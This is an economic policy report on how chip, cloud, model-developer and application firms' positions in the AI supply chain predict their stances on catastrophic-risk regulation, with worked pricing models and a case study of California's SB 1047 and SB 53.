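# How a firm's place in the AI supply chain predicts its stance on catastrophic risk regulation

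## The layers of the AI industry and the rules at issue

The AI supply chain has four layers. Chip designers sell processors, cloud companies rent out data centres full of them, model developers use that computing power to train AI systems, and application firms put the systems into software for offices and homes. Firms in different layers have taken very different views of how far governments should restrain the most capable models.

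One such disagreement became public in September 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry has to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both responded favourably (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A Korean news report also counted Demis Hassabis of Google among the sympathisers (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the supplier Nvidia, whose chips power much of the industry, was one of the sharpest critics. Speaking after Amodei at a Salesforce conference, he told the audience "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Days later he said in a television interview that the people warning of catastrophe must have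 ulterior reasons (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

Neither position seems to fit the idea that firms simply fight the rules that bind them. Amodei was asking for rules that would bind Anthropic, while Huang was objecting mostly to rules on Nvidia's customers. Export controls on chips do bind Nvidia, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) makes clear that Amodei wants to keep them. Guessing at motives doesn't settle much, because anyone can do it. Huang suspects the developers' motives, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A more definite starting point is what each firm sells and what else has to be cheap before customers will buy it.

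### What each layer sells, and where the profit goes

The main product of the chip layer is the accelerator, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia dominates this market, and AMD is its best-known rival. In a March 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti put Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the usual kind of accelerator, above 90%. They also trace part of Nvidia's market power to CUDA, the company's software for writing code that runs on these chips. Programmers have settled on CUDA, which works only with Nvidia's processors, so a customer who changes supplier has to rework software.

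NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Operating income was $77.5 billion, about 67% of revenue. Hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue. The remaining $47.5 billion came from specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

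Most of those chips go to the cloud layer, where firms rent out computing power to customers who can't or won't build their own data centres. Synergy Research Group estimated that three companies held 61% of this market in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Oracle had 4%, and CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in computing for AI, had 2%. The whole market was worth $168 billion that quarter. These figures cover all kinds of business computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the supply for AI. Cloud firms have also been profitable, though less so than Nvidia. Gambacorta and Shreeti cited margins of 30% for Amazon's cloud arm and 38% for Microsoft's, but those figures are now several years old.

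Model developers rent or buy that computing power, train models with it, and sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, firms that train models at or near the highest current capability. Meta and the French company Mistral also develop large models. Individuals usually pay these companies a subscription, and businesses usually pay by the token, a chunk of text a few characters long.

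Anthropic's filing for its share offering shows revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to use, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Serving those customers cost $2.4 billion, about 15% of revenue. Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. So selling the current model is very profitable, but most of the proceeds go into the next one. The company has also promised cloud providers at least $475 billion in future purchases. It owes much of that even if demand falls, while many of its own customers can cut back or leave at short notice.

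In 2026, most of the visible profit in the AI industry was in the chip layer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to the Bloomberg figures in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Nvidia's operating income over roughly the same months was about forty times as large. The comparison is loose, since the two firms use different accounting measures and Anthropic could earn more now by spending less on research, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain.

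The application layer is harder to measure, because its firms sell AI features together with older software. Salesforce sells software for managing customers, ServiceNow sells systems for running IT departments and other office work, Notion makes a tool for notes and documents, and Perplexity runs an AI search service. All of them are deployers, firms that use someone else's model in their own products or operations. They have a hold on their customers, whose records and habits are already tied to the software, but they face competition from model developers that sell applications too. OpenAI's ChatGPT took 60% of visits to chatbots in 2024, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti.

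### Open-weight and closed models

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are well-known examples. A closed model, such as Claude, stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers send their requests there.

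A buyer does not have to pay the developer of an open-weight model. The buyer pays mostly for computing, and can shop around for it. For a regulator, the important difference is that nobody can recall a published model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the whole system. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these once the weights are on other people's machines, and it loses much of its power to repair a safeguard that fails.

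### Complements

Two products are complements when a lower price or greater supply of one raises demand for the other. Flights and hotel rooms are an example. When airlines cut fares to an island, more people book rooms there, so hotel owners have good reason to oppose a tax on flights even though hotels would not pay it.

Chips and models are related in much the same way. When capable models are cheap and plentiful, more businesses use them, and demand grows for the processors that run them. Cloud providers gain in the same way, and application firms gain when the models inside their products cost less. Model developers, in turn, benefit from cheap chips and cloud computing. Products within one layer are usually substitutes, so a customer who picks an open-weight model may stop paying for a closed one.

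When a model is cheap because it needs less computing for each task, however, chip sales rise only if total use grows faster than efficiency. Nvidia benefits from heavy use of models, which low prices normally encourage but don't guarantee.

### Integrated firms and shared ownership

Most of the large companies are integrated firms, meaning they are active in several layers. Google is the most complete example, with its own accelerators, a cloud business, frontier models, and applications such as its search engine.

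| Firm | Main layer in AI | Also active in |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Models |
| AMD | Chips | |
| Amazon | Cloud | Chips, models, applications |
| Microsoft | Cloud | Chips, models, applications |
| Oracle | Cloud | Applications |
| CoreWeave | Cloud | |
| Google | Models | Chips, cloud, applications |
| OpenAI | Models | Applications |
| Anthropic | Models | Applications |
| Meta | Models | Applications; chips and data centres, mainly for its own use |
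| Mistral | Models | Applications |
| Salesforce, ServiceNow, Notion, Perplexity | Applications | |

Firms keep expanding into other layers. Synergy's cloud ranking now includes Anthropic at 2% and SpaceX at 3%, and secwatch.observer lists an agreement by Nvidia to buy Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download open-weight models. The purchase would give Nvidia, the largest chip seller, a direct stake in how easily these models circulate.

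Ownership blurs the layers further. After the share offering, Amazon would hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and the cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and direct competitor. Microsoft has a similarly mixed relationship with OpenAI, in which it is a major investor.

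Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the relationships among 25 leading companies and found that model developers and cloud companies had by then mostly joined up through partnerships. Aguirre's tentative explanation was that developers needed reliable access to computing power for large training runs, and that the big technology companies wanted AI for their wider range of products.

This makes a firm's politics harder to predict. A rule that hurts Anthropic hurts Amazon as a shareholder and cloud provider, but it might help Amazon's own models. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic generally carry no votes, so Anthropic's public positions can't be treated as theirs. AMD, CoreWeave, and Nvidia before the Hugging Face purchase are cleaner tests than Google of whether a firm's place in the supply chain predicts its stance.

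### What the rules would do

Catastrophic risk regulation means rules meant to prevent the most capable AI models from causing mass casualties or comparable large-scale harm, or from escaping human control. It does not cover rules on privacy, copyright or biased hiring software. The proposals differ mainly in what they require, and therefore in which layer of the industry bears the cost of compliance.

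Disclosure and testing rules are the mildest. They require a frontier developer to assess its models for dangerous capabilities, publish its safety procedures, report serious incidents or let outsiders check its work. Three of the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation in November 2026 are of this kind: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

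Liability rules determine who pays after something goes wrong. Their effect depends heavily on drafting, because a law can place the cost on the developer, on the deployer whose product caused the harm, or on both. A law can also protect a firm, for instance by shielding it from lawsuits if it followed a set procedure. Huang prefers existing law, and Hong quoted the accusation that developers who talk of doomsday really want relief from the laws already in force.

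Other proposals work through cloud providers. The most basic is a know-your-customer rule, which would require providers to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could also secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Providers already hold billing data and basic technical data, which would probably let them tell a training run from everyday use and estimate its size. They would need access to a customer's code and data to check what data the customer trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took a first step with identification rules for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

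Limits on releasing weights fall almost entirely on open-weight developers and the people who use their models. A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. It could also restrict publication indirectly by requiring every developer to be able to shut its model down, which a closed developer can do but a developer that has published its weights cannot.

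Limits on chip sales are the only type of rule that directly affects the chip layer. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China to hold back the models that Chinese developers can train. According to secwatch.observer's summary, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the quarter after October 2026.

The most far-reaching rules limit training. They might cap the computing power used in a training run, require a licence or a waiting period before one starts, or restrict the use of AI to build its successors. The last two of Amodei's principles, speed limits on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier, are of this type. A limit on training directly binds a handful of developers, but it could also reduce orders for chips and cloud computing.

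Pre-emption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject, can apply to nearly any of these rules. A firm may favour it because it wants one national rule or because it wants none, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

### Where firms put their positions on record

This report classifies a firm's position on a named rule, based on the public record, as support, support if amended, oppose, or no public stance. Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of document, some more reliable than others.

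US federal law requires firms that lobby above a set threshold to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills and issues they worked on. They don't have to break down the spending by bill or say whether they supported or opposed each one.

Comments to government agencies are much more detailed. A company may write twenty pages on which clauses it would change and why, and these requests often reveal more about its position than the support it expresses at the start. But companies write comments for the public record, and only when an agency asks for them.

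Letters to legislators or governors usually commit the signatory to a side, but they go out of date quickly, since a firm may oppose a bill in June and accept an amended version in August. A letter with many signatories shows only what all of them could agree to. Bill analyses by legislative staff help date a firm's position. In California they commonly list the organisations that have registered support for or opposition to a particular version. A company can keep its name off the list by letting a trade association object for it, so a missing name is weak evidence of indifference.

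Speeches, essays and interviews fill some of the gaps, but they commit a firm to very little. It is useful to check them against what the firm tells investors, because securities law penalises misleading investors. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Amodei made the same distinction in his September essay, with much more emphasis on the danger.

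## What economic theory predicts each layer will want

A firm's public statements are easier to judge when compared with what it would say if it cared only about profit. Economists can predict this from the firm's complements, which explain why firms in different layers disagree, and from its competitors, which explain disagreements within a layer. Both ideas are older than the AI industry, and some of the best evidence for them comes from American climate policy.

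### Why a seller wants its complements cheap

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined that copper and zinc were used only to make brass, and that a different monopolist sold each. Brass would then cost more than if one monopolist owned both metals, because a copper seller who raises prices has no reason to consider the zinc sales that are lost as a result. The more separately owned ingredients a product has, the higher its price. Cournot also analyzed a tax on one of the metals when many firms compete to supply each. The price of the taxed metal rises by less than the tax, and the price of the other metal falls, so a tax on copper also hurts zinc producers.

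Complements also affect who profits from an invention. Innovators often earn little from their work, and Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, argued that when imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets instead. This applies to AI models to the extent that competitors can match them quickly, because customers can then switch models but still have to pay for computing.

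The programmer Joel Spolsky made the business version of the argument in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), writing that "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." By a commodity, Spolsky means a product that several competitors sell in versions so similar that buyers choose on price. Microsoft helped turn PCs into a commodity by licensing its operating system to IBM without granting exclusive rights. Other manufacturers could then sell near-identical PCs, competition lowered the price, and people bought more PCs, which needed Microsoft's software. Spolsky explained corporate spending on open-source software in the same way. IBM funded it because IBM was becoming a consulting business, and clients have more use for consultants when software is cheap.

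Spolsky admitted that some of his cases fit his argument badly. Sun Microsystems made computers, yet it promoted Java, a system for writing programs that run on any company's computers, which made its own machines easier to replace. Spolsky blamed this on Sun's hatred of Microsoft. Netscape gave away its web browser, and he thought its managers might not have known what they were doing. An argument from interests can predict what a firm will do only if the firm understands its interests and acts on them, and not all firms do.

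For a chip company, the complement equivalent to the cheap PC is an open-weight model. A rule that makes such models expensive to publish, or leaves fewer firms able to offer them, tends to raise the price of that complement.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose that each unit of AI services requires one unit of chips and one unit of model use. Customers buy Q = 100 − P units, where P is the total price. Chips and models cost nothing to produce. A single firm sells chips and sets its price, c, first. The model makers see c and then set their price, m, so P = c + m.

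If several model makers sell interchangeable models, they undercut one another until m falls to zero. The chip seller then earns c × (100 − c), which is largest when c = 50. Customers buy 50 units, the chip seller earns 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the model makers earn nothing.

Now suppose there is only one model maker. It maximises m × (100 − c − m) by setting m = (100 − c)/2, so sales are also (100 − c)/2. The chip seller anticipates this and maximises c × (100 − c)/2. Its best price is still 50, but the model maker adds 25, so customers pay 75 per unit and buy only 25 units. The chip seller earns 50 × 25 = 1,250 and the model maker earns 25 × 25 = 625.

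The final case again starts with competing model makers, but a safety rule adds a cost of 10 to each unit of model use, and only one of them survives. The survivor maximises (m − 10) × (100 − c − m), which gives m = (110 − c)/2 and sales of (90 − c)/2. The chip seller maximises c × (90 − c)/2, so it charges 45. The survivor charges 32.50, and customers buy 22.5 units. The chip seller earns 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.50. The survivor keeps 22.50 per unit after compliance costs and earns 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25.

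| Situation | Chip price | Model price | Units sold | Chip seller's profit | Model makers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing model makers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One model maker | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1,250 | 625 |
| Competing model makers, with the rule | 45 | 10 | 45 | 2,025 | 0 |
| One model maker, with the rule | 45 | 32.50 | 22.5 | 1,012.50 | 506.25 |

The rule applies only to model makers, but it cuts the chip seller's profit by about 60% and raises the surviving model maker's profit from zero to 506.25. Most of the chip seller's loss comes from the loss of competition among model makers. If the rule added the same cost and every model maker survived, the chip seller would lose only 475. A chip seller should therefore mind a safety rule much less when many model makers can afford to comply.

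A developer that already had no competitors would see its profit fall from 625 to 506.25 and should oppose the rule, because developers benefit from it only if it removes competitors.

### Which assumptions matter

The order of pricing affects how the two sellers split the profit, but not which side the chip seller takes. *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (Linnemer, 2022) showed that, with straight-line demand like this, customers pay more when one seller prices first than when both price at the same time. If the chip seller and a lone model maker price at the same time, each earns about 1,111, or 900 with the rule. The model maker does better this way, but the chip seller would still much rather have 2,500.

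The chip seller's market power matters more. If several firms sold interchangeable chips, the chip price would fall to zero and a lone model maker would earn the 2,500. Model developers therefore want many competing suppliers of computing, just as the chip seller wants many competing model developers. AMD should also have less at stake than Nvidia, because it has less power over its prices. Cloud providers want cheap models, as chip companies do, but they are also one more seller between the chip and the customer. A cloud monopolist between the chip seller and a lone model maker would raise the total price from 75 to 87.50 and cut the chip seller's profit from 1,250 to 625.

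Shortages don't necessarily remove the conflict. Suppose the chip seller can make only 40 units. If model makers compete, it sells all 40 at 60 each and earns 2,400. If a rule then adds 10 to the cost of model use, it still sells all 40, but at 50 each, and earns 2,000. Cournot proved that, in general, a tax on one component lowers the price of the other, even when the other is in fixed supply. But a chip company with a waiting list that charges less than its customers would pay might keep the same price and sales.

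The example leaves out any benefit from the rule. Customers might pay more for AI they trusted. If all the model makers survived, the chip seller would break even once customers valued each unit at 10 more than before. If only one survived, customers would have to value each unit at about 51 more for the chip seller to break even. The example also doesn't count the harm from a catastrophe, which a chip company's managers may want to avoid for reasons unrelated to sales.

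A rule's effect on the chip seller also depends on how much compliance costs. A cost of 10 is a fifth of what customers pay in the competitive case. A disclosure duty that added 0.1 per unit would cost the chip seller about 5 out of 2,500, as long as competition survived. On this argument, chip companies will be indifferent to mild rules unless they expect stricter ones to follow.

Real model markets have elements of both monopoly and competition. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found that high training costs and low running costs push the most capable models towards natural monopoly, while competition behind the frontier is intense and includes many open models. Limits on releasing weights would reduce that competition, so theory predicts that chip companies will fight them hardest. Vipra and Korinek also warned that competition might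 lead developers to release products sooner and invest less in safety research, so the market that is best for chip companies may not be the safest.

### Rules that cost competitors more

Economists use complements to explain why a firm would fight a rule that binds someone else, and they look at the firm's competitors to explain why it might welcome a rule that binds itself.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) pointed out that a firm can push competitors out of a market by raising their costs. The better-known method is to cut prices until they give up, but that is expensive for the firm that does it. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* summarizes two further advantages identified in this work. The strategy can be profitable even if the competitor stays in the market, and the gains can come in the short run. Regulation can raise competitors' costs in this way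 if one firm can comply cheaply and others can't.

Firms that want such rules often have more idealistic allies. The economist Bruce Yandle called these alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the legal shops closed. Yandle writes in *Rethinking Protection of Competition and Competitors* that consumer and environmental groups may similarly support an industry's favoured rule without seeing what it does to competition.

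A developer that would gain from a safety rule may still be right that the danger is real, just as the Baptists could be right about drink even though the bootleggers profited.

A firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs, but only if the rule raises its competitors' costs by enough. In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), Kennard derived this threshold for climate policy. In the model, two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. If they produce q₁ and q₂, the price is A − q₁ − q₂, where A measures the size of the market. Regulation adds k₁ to the first firm's cost per unit and k₂ to the second's, and there are no other costs.

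The first firm's profit is q₁ × (A − q₁ − q₂ − k₁). For any given q₂, its best output is q₁ = (A − q₂ − k₁)/2. By the same reasoning, the second firm's best output is q₂ = (A − q₁ − k₂)/2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

q₁ = (A − 2k₁ + k₂)/3

The first firm's margin on each unit also equals q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. Without regulation, its output would be A/3. Because the firm's own added cost counts twice in the formula and its competitor's counts once, regulation raises the firm's profit exactly when k₂ is greater than 2k₁. This means the rule must add less than half as much to the firm's unit cost as to its competitor's.

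With A = 100 and no rule, each firm produces 33.3 units and earns 1,111. Suppose a rule adds 4 to the first firm's unit cost and 10 to the second's. The first firm then produces 34 units and earns 1,156, while the second produces 28 and earns 784. The price rises from 33.3 to 38, so customers pay for part of the first firm's gain. If the first firm's added cost were 5, its profit would not change. If it were 6, the firm would earn only 1,067 and should oppose the rule, even though its competitor would lose more.

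The threshold is easier to meet in a market with more firms. According to the supplementary material for *The Enemy of My Enemy*, a firm in a market of N firms gains if its added cost is below (N − 1)/N of its competitors' average. With five firms that is 80%, and with ten it is 90%. A firm is less likely to support a rule that doesn't cover all its competitors. If only three of the five firms are subject to the rule, each of the three gains only if its added cost is below 40% of the average for the other two. An American developer of closed models that competes with Chinese open-weight models therefore has a reason to want rules that cover those models, or limits on the chips used to train them.

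Many safety duties don't add a cost per unit, however. Writing a safety plan or paying an auditor costs roughly the same however much customers use the model. Hviid and Olczak noted that the traditional theory concentrates instead on costs that vary with output. In the two-firm example, a fixed cost of 500 takes 500 from each firm and helps neither. With a fixed cost of 1,200, both lose money if both stay, but if one leaves, the other earns 2,500 − 1,200 = 1,300, which is more than the original 1,111. So a fixed duty helps a developer commercially only if it is heavy enough to drive out competitors or keep new ones from entering. A developer that already does the required work loses nothing from a lighter duty but gains little, so if it campaigns for one, it probably has another motive.

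### Two tests from climate policy

Kennard tested the argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but stalled in the Senate. The aluminium industry fits the argument. Alcoa, which had secured hydroelectric power for nearly 70% of its smelting, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda, which bought power for its only smelter from a utility that ran almost entirely on coal, lobbied against it.

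For the statistical test, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms. A firm counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and backed the bill in public. Kennard estimated competitors' costs by the share located in postal areas that use a lot of coal power and, separately, by the share in areas with coal reserves. Gaps in the data reduced the samples to 531 firms for the first measure and about 2,700 for the second. On either measure, an increase of one standard deviation from the average raised the probability of lobbying for the bill by around 70% of the base rate.

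The firm's own location had no statistically significant effect. Kennard took this as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. That may be right, but it fits poorly with a model in which a firm's own cost counts twice as much as its competitor's. The location measure may just be too crude, since Kennard used headquarters addresses and about 15% of the 100 firms checked had no production near their headquarters. The results held up under simulated errors of that size, but they are still correlations. They support the claim that some firms back costly rules because of the costs those rules impose on competitors, but they don't confirm the exact threshold.

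Cory, Lerner and Osgood (2021) studied suppliers and customers in *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition*. They identified more than 80 public coalitions on American climate policy, with over 13,000 members between them. Twenty-seven opposed action, and most of the opposition came from firms and associations outside the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity.

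Links in the supply chain explained much of this. Firms that bought inputs from heavy emitters or sold to them were much more likely to join an opposing coalition. For example, Cory and colleagues note that if a carbon tax made aluminium more expensive, bauxite miners would lose sales and aluminium's buyers would pay more. Organisations that had publicly opposed cutting emissions also accounted for 66% of US lobbying on climate policy, though that figure doesn't show which side each lobbying report was on.

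Chip companies are in roughly the position of the bauxite miners, and application firms are in that of the buyers, which suggests that much of the industry could oppose a rule on a few model developers. The comparison probably overstates how strongly they would oppose mild rules. A carbon price passes along the supply chain in proportion to the carbon in each product, but a reporting duty on a frontier developer might add almost nothing to what its customers pay.

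### Where the theory gives no clear answer

Application firms want cheap models, which gives them a reason to oppose duties on model developers. But they may also support those duties, because they want somebody else to be responsible when a model causes harm. If compliance added a steady, predictable cost to each unit, it would hardly matter who paid it first, because prices would adjust. In the worked example, profits are the same whether the model maker or its customer pays the 10. Lawsuits, however, are unpredictable, and one large claim could bankrupt a small software company, so application firms should care a great deal about who is liable.

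Cheaper inputs may not always benefit application firms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one developer selling to two competing application firms. In the model, as computing became cheaper, the developer's profit rose but the application firms' profits sometimes fell. Policies that made the application firms compete harder on quality always shifted money from them to the developer. The paper examines consumer policies rather than catastrophe rules, but it shows how the two layers' interests can conflict.

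An integrated firm that made models and owned the only source of chips would earn 2,500 in the example whether or not it had competitors in models, since those competitors would need its chips. The safety rule would cost it 475 in either case, so it should oppose the rule. No real company is in that position. Google has its own chips and cloud business, but so do other companies. If a rule removed open-weight models, Google's models might gain customers while its cloud business lost some, and an outsider can't easily tell which effect would be larger.

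Politics can also lead a firm to take a position that doesn't match its economic interest. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, distinguish sincere support, which matches that interest, from strategic support, which a firm offers because it expects some rule to pass and would like a milder one. Strategic support can disappear quickly when the political climate changes. Firms that would benefit from a rule may also keep quiet while the government is hostile to it. Firms in every layer could therefore change their positions after an election, even if what they sell stays the same.

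### The predictions

The predictions have to be more accurate than the simple baseline that every firm opposes every rule that binds it, whatever its layer. This baseline is close to the conventional view that Vormedal and Meckling set out to refine, and it is often right. It gives firms no reason to take a side on rules that don't bind them, so we would expect them to stay silent on those rules. Pre-emption removes state laws, so the baseline predicts that firms bound by those laws will support it.

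| Type of rule | Chips | Cloud | Closed-model developers | Open-weight developers | Applications | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and testing by frontier developers | No public stance | No public stance | Support | Oppose | Support | Frontier developers oppose |
| Liability for developers | Oppose | Oppose | Support if amended | Oppose | Support | Developers oppose |
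| Know-your-customer duty | No public stance | Support if amended | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | Cloud providers oppose |
| Limits on releasing weights | Oppose | Oppose | Support | Oppose | Oppose | Open-weight developers oppose |
| Limits on chip exports | Oppose | Support if amended | Support | Support | No public stance | Chip companies oppose |
| Limits on training | Oppose | Oppose | Support if amended | Oppose | No public stance | Frontier developers oppose |
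| Pre-emption of state AI laws | Support | Support | Support if amended | Support | Support | Firms bound by state laws support |

Economic theory predicts that closed-model developers will ask for protection from lawsuits if they follow set procedures, training limits that bind all their serious competitors, and a federal standard to replace any state laws that Congress overrides. Large cloud providers should accept a know-your-customer duty that requires little data beyond what they already hold, while smaller providers have more reason to object. American cloud companies gain from export limits that keep more chips at home, but they should want exemptions for their own data centres abroad. American open-weight developers should support export limits because they compete with Chinese open-weight developers, unless they need the restricted chips themselves.

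The predictions for application firms are the least certain. The prediction that they will support disclosure assumes that complying costs them little, and the prediction that they will oppose limits on open weights assumes that they use open-weight models or benefit from the price competition those models create. An integrated firm, which operates in several layers, gets the prediction for its main layer, but with less confidence than a firm that operates in only one. Google counts as a closed-model developer, and Meta counts as an open-weight developer when it publishes its models' weights.

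Some of these predictions are poor tests because the baseline makes them too. Nvidia's opposition to export controls, for instance, would fit either account. A closed-model developer's support for a rule that binds itself would count against the baseline, but a developer that sincerely feared a catastrophe would also support such a rule. Campaigning by chip and cloud companies against rules on other companies' models would be better evidence that a firm's layer matters.

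## California's two frontier AI bills, 2024 and 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on catastrophic AI risk, and California's legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, after a tech industry campaign that Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described as intense. Newsom signed a much milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Many of the same organisations took positions on both bills, so comparing them gives some idea of how opposition changes when the duties are lighter, although a presidential election and an expert report in between may also have affected those positions.

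### What each bill required

SB 1047 went through several versions. In spring 2024 it covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or could be expected to perform as well as one that did. Before training, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could rule out dangerous capabilities, or else adopt a list of safeguards (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). By June the bill covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) stressed that only new legislation could change that figure.

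According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the final version required a developer to have, before training began, a safety protocol, security against theft and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it had to hire an outside auditor. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest models covered.

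SB 1047 also affected who might be liable after a disaster. In a letter to Newsom in August 2024, Anthropic (2024) welcomed the bill's clarification that a developer could share responsibility for foreseeable harm by its model's users. The quality of the developer's safety protocol would help determine whether it did. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for itself and 13 other associations, thought the same provisions would make developers liable for whatever third parties did with their models.

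The bill also covered cloud providers whose computing clusters could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the provider had to record who the customer was and what the computing was for, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. It also had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut the work down. Fines for providers started at $50,000, far below those for developers.

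SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The state does not decide what goes into the framework. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

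| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
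| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Liability for harm | A poor safety protocol could count against the developer | No new rule |
| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of training compute costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud providers | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut down training | No duties |

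### Who took which side

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed SB 1047, over three times as many as supported it, according to a Senate tally reported in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. In the table below, "not listed" means a name is missing from the register of positions in the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53.

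| Layer or group | Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | No public stance found | Not listed |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Oppose | Not listed |
| Closed models | OpenAI | Oppose | Not listed |
| Closed models | Google | Oppose | Not listed |
| Closed models | Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautious approval | Support |
| Closed models | Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Support | Not listed |
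| Open-weight models | Meta | Oppose | Not listed |
| Open-weight models | AI Alliance | Oppose | Not listed |
| Mostly applications | Founders on Y Combinator's letter | Oppose | Not listed |
| Investors | National Venture Capital Association, Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Not listed |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Oppose | Oppose unless amended |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Oppose |

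Economic theory predicted that closed-model developers would support testing and disclosure and would accept liability with some changes. OpenAI and Google did neither, and their opposition fits the simple baseline in which firms resist any rule that binds them. Anthropic and Musk fit that baseline badly. But Musk's support is weak evidence for the theory, because he endorsed the bill in a social media post and *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* notes that he described himself as a long-standing advocate of AI regulation.

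In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) objected mostly to regulation at the state level. It argued that federal agencies should handle risks such as biological weapons, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. It named hardly any duties that it could not perform. Senate committee staff had already quoted Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he called it vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including external testing. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI really wanted a federal version, but it risked little by asking for one when Congress was unlikely to pass anything soon. Anthropic also thought federal rules might be best in theory, but it supported state action because it expected Congress to be too slow.

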